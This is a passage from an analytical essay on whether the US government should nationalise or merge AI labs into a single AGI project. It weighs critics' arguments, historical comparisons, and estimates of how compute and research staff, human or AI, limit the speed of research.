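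In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full government ownership of AI companies and partial stakes in them. He argues that markets discover which ideas work because many firms try them out and constantly compete, whereas under nationalisation officials would have to decide which firms and technical solutions to support. This objection is convincing if nobody knows how to build AGI, since officials could easily stop the approach that would have worked. It is less convincing if the labs already agree on the approach and mostly need more computing power. A government that bought shares but left research decisions to the company would also avoid much of the problem.

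Other critics doubt that a government could build a competitive system. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian predicts that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished. His reasons, largely the same as Lockwood's, are a shortage of staff and political interference in the choice of data centre sites. This is a good argument against a new government laboratory but a weaker one against a takeover, which would start with working teams and data centres, although Nighohossian expects a takeover to face the same political pressures.

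#### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

A US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI in November 2024. Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons can mislead because they have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose model. Much of the harm from AI could come after release, when many people use the model. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with such threats, so finishing sooner would not necessarily count as success.

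The difference also affects speed. Atomic bombs had no commercial market in 1944, but AI labs sell access to their models and use the income to help pay for the next ones. If a secret project ended those sales, Congress would need to replace the income and also pay for any expansion.

Chessen and Martell think Apollo is a better model than the Manhattan Project because it was public and civilian, and tried to involve the whole country. They estimate that each project took about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or $100 billion today. That is less than half of what Amazon alone was expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Spending that share of GDP let the government far outspend any rival pursuing the same goal in the 1940s and 1960s, but it would not do so in AI.

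Their programme would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, which could help if current methods stop improving. But much of the rest, such as education, energy, data and help for small businesses, would do more to spread AI through the economy than to bring AGI sooner.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) deals most directly with the effect on speed. Pooling computing power would speed up a single project, while bureaucracy and a loss of innovation would slow it down. China might also respond by speeding up its own work or by trying to slow down the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought calls the net effect unclear. It tentatively opposes a single project because of the danger of concentrating so much power. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) also focuses on control, and argues that the government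 should take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs". People's views on speed therefore don't determine whether they support a state takeover.

### If AI does much of the research

AI systems may soon do much of the labs' research. Computing power should then matter more, because a lab would need it to run these systems as well as their experiments. Human staff might matter less, but that is less certain.

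The answer depends partly on whether a lab can make up for a shortage of staff with more computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they looked at how far the labs shifted towards computing power. Their measure, the *elasticity of substitution*, is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. A value well above one means computing power and staff can easily replace each other, and a value of zero means a lab needs them in fixed proportions.

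The main model gave an estimate of 2.58. A second model used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, since bigger models make each experiment more expensive, and gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two models therefore support opposite conclusions.

The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

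The answer would matter a lot after a takeover. Suppose the state keeps the computers of three equal labs, but so many researchers resign that it has only one lab's worth of staff. If staff and computing power start with equal weight, then with an elasticity of 2.58 the project has 1.9 times the effective inputs of a single lab and a break-even efficiency of 73%. With an elasticity of zero, the extra computers are useless and the break-even efficiency is 100%. If everyone had stayed, the break-even efficiency would have been 58%.

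AI researchers would change this by letting computing power supply the labour too. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab's total research labour is:

L = H + (A × K)/c

H is the number of human researchers, A the quality of the lab's algorithms, K the computing power available to run AI researchers, and c the computing power each AI researcher needs. As A and K grow, humans become a small share of the total research workforce, so a project that took over the labs' computers and models would lose less when people resigned. Computing power becomes more important whether or not staff and computing power can replace each other. If they can't, the labs would soon have plenty of AI researchers but too little computing power for their experiments.

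Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, where better technology gradually shrinks the share that only people can do. While such tasks remain, they limit the whole process. If a project takes 100 days and AI cuts 90 of them to almost nothing, the other 10 days of human work still limit the gain to a factor of ten. A lab might then need far fewer people, but losing one of them would set its research back more.

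*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers staff and several kinds of computing power as possible bottlenecks. A lab could run short of computing power for experiments, for running AI systems as researchers or for training new models. This favours the private companies, which own most of the computers at present. A new government laboratory would also have worse AI researchers if those companies kept their best models for internal use. A merged project would have the best models from the start, and could shorten the standstill by keeping its AI researchers at work while the companies reorganised.

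Faster research would also make a merger less likely to bring AGI forward. If AI speeds up the merged project and the private labs equally, the project still needs 22 months to catch up, as in the original example, but the labs are more likely to have built AGI by then. Labs that would have needed 36 months at today's pace would need only 12 if AI tripled their speed. The merger would then delay AGI by about three months instead of bringing it forward by four.
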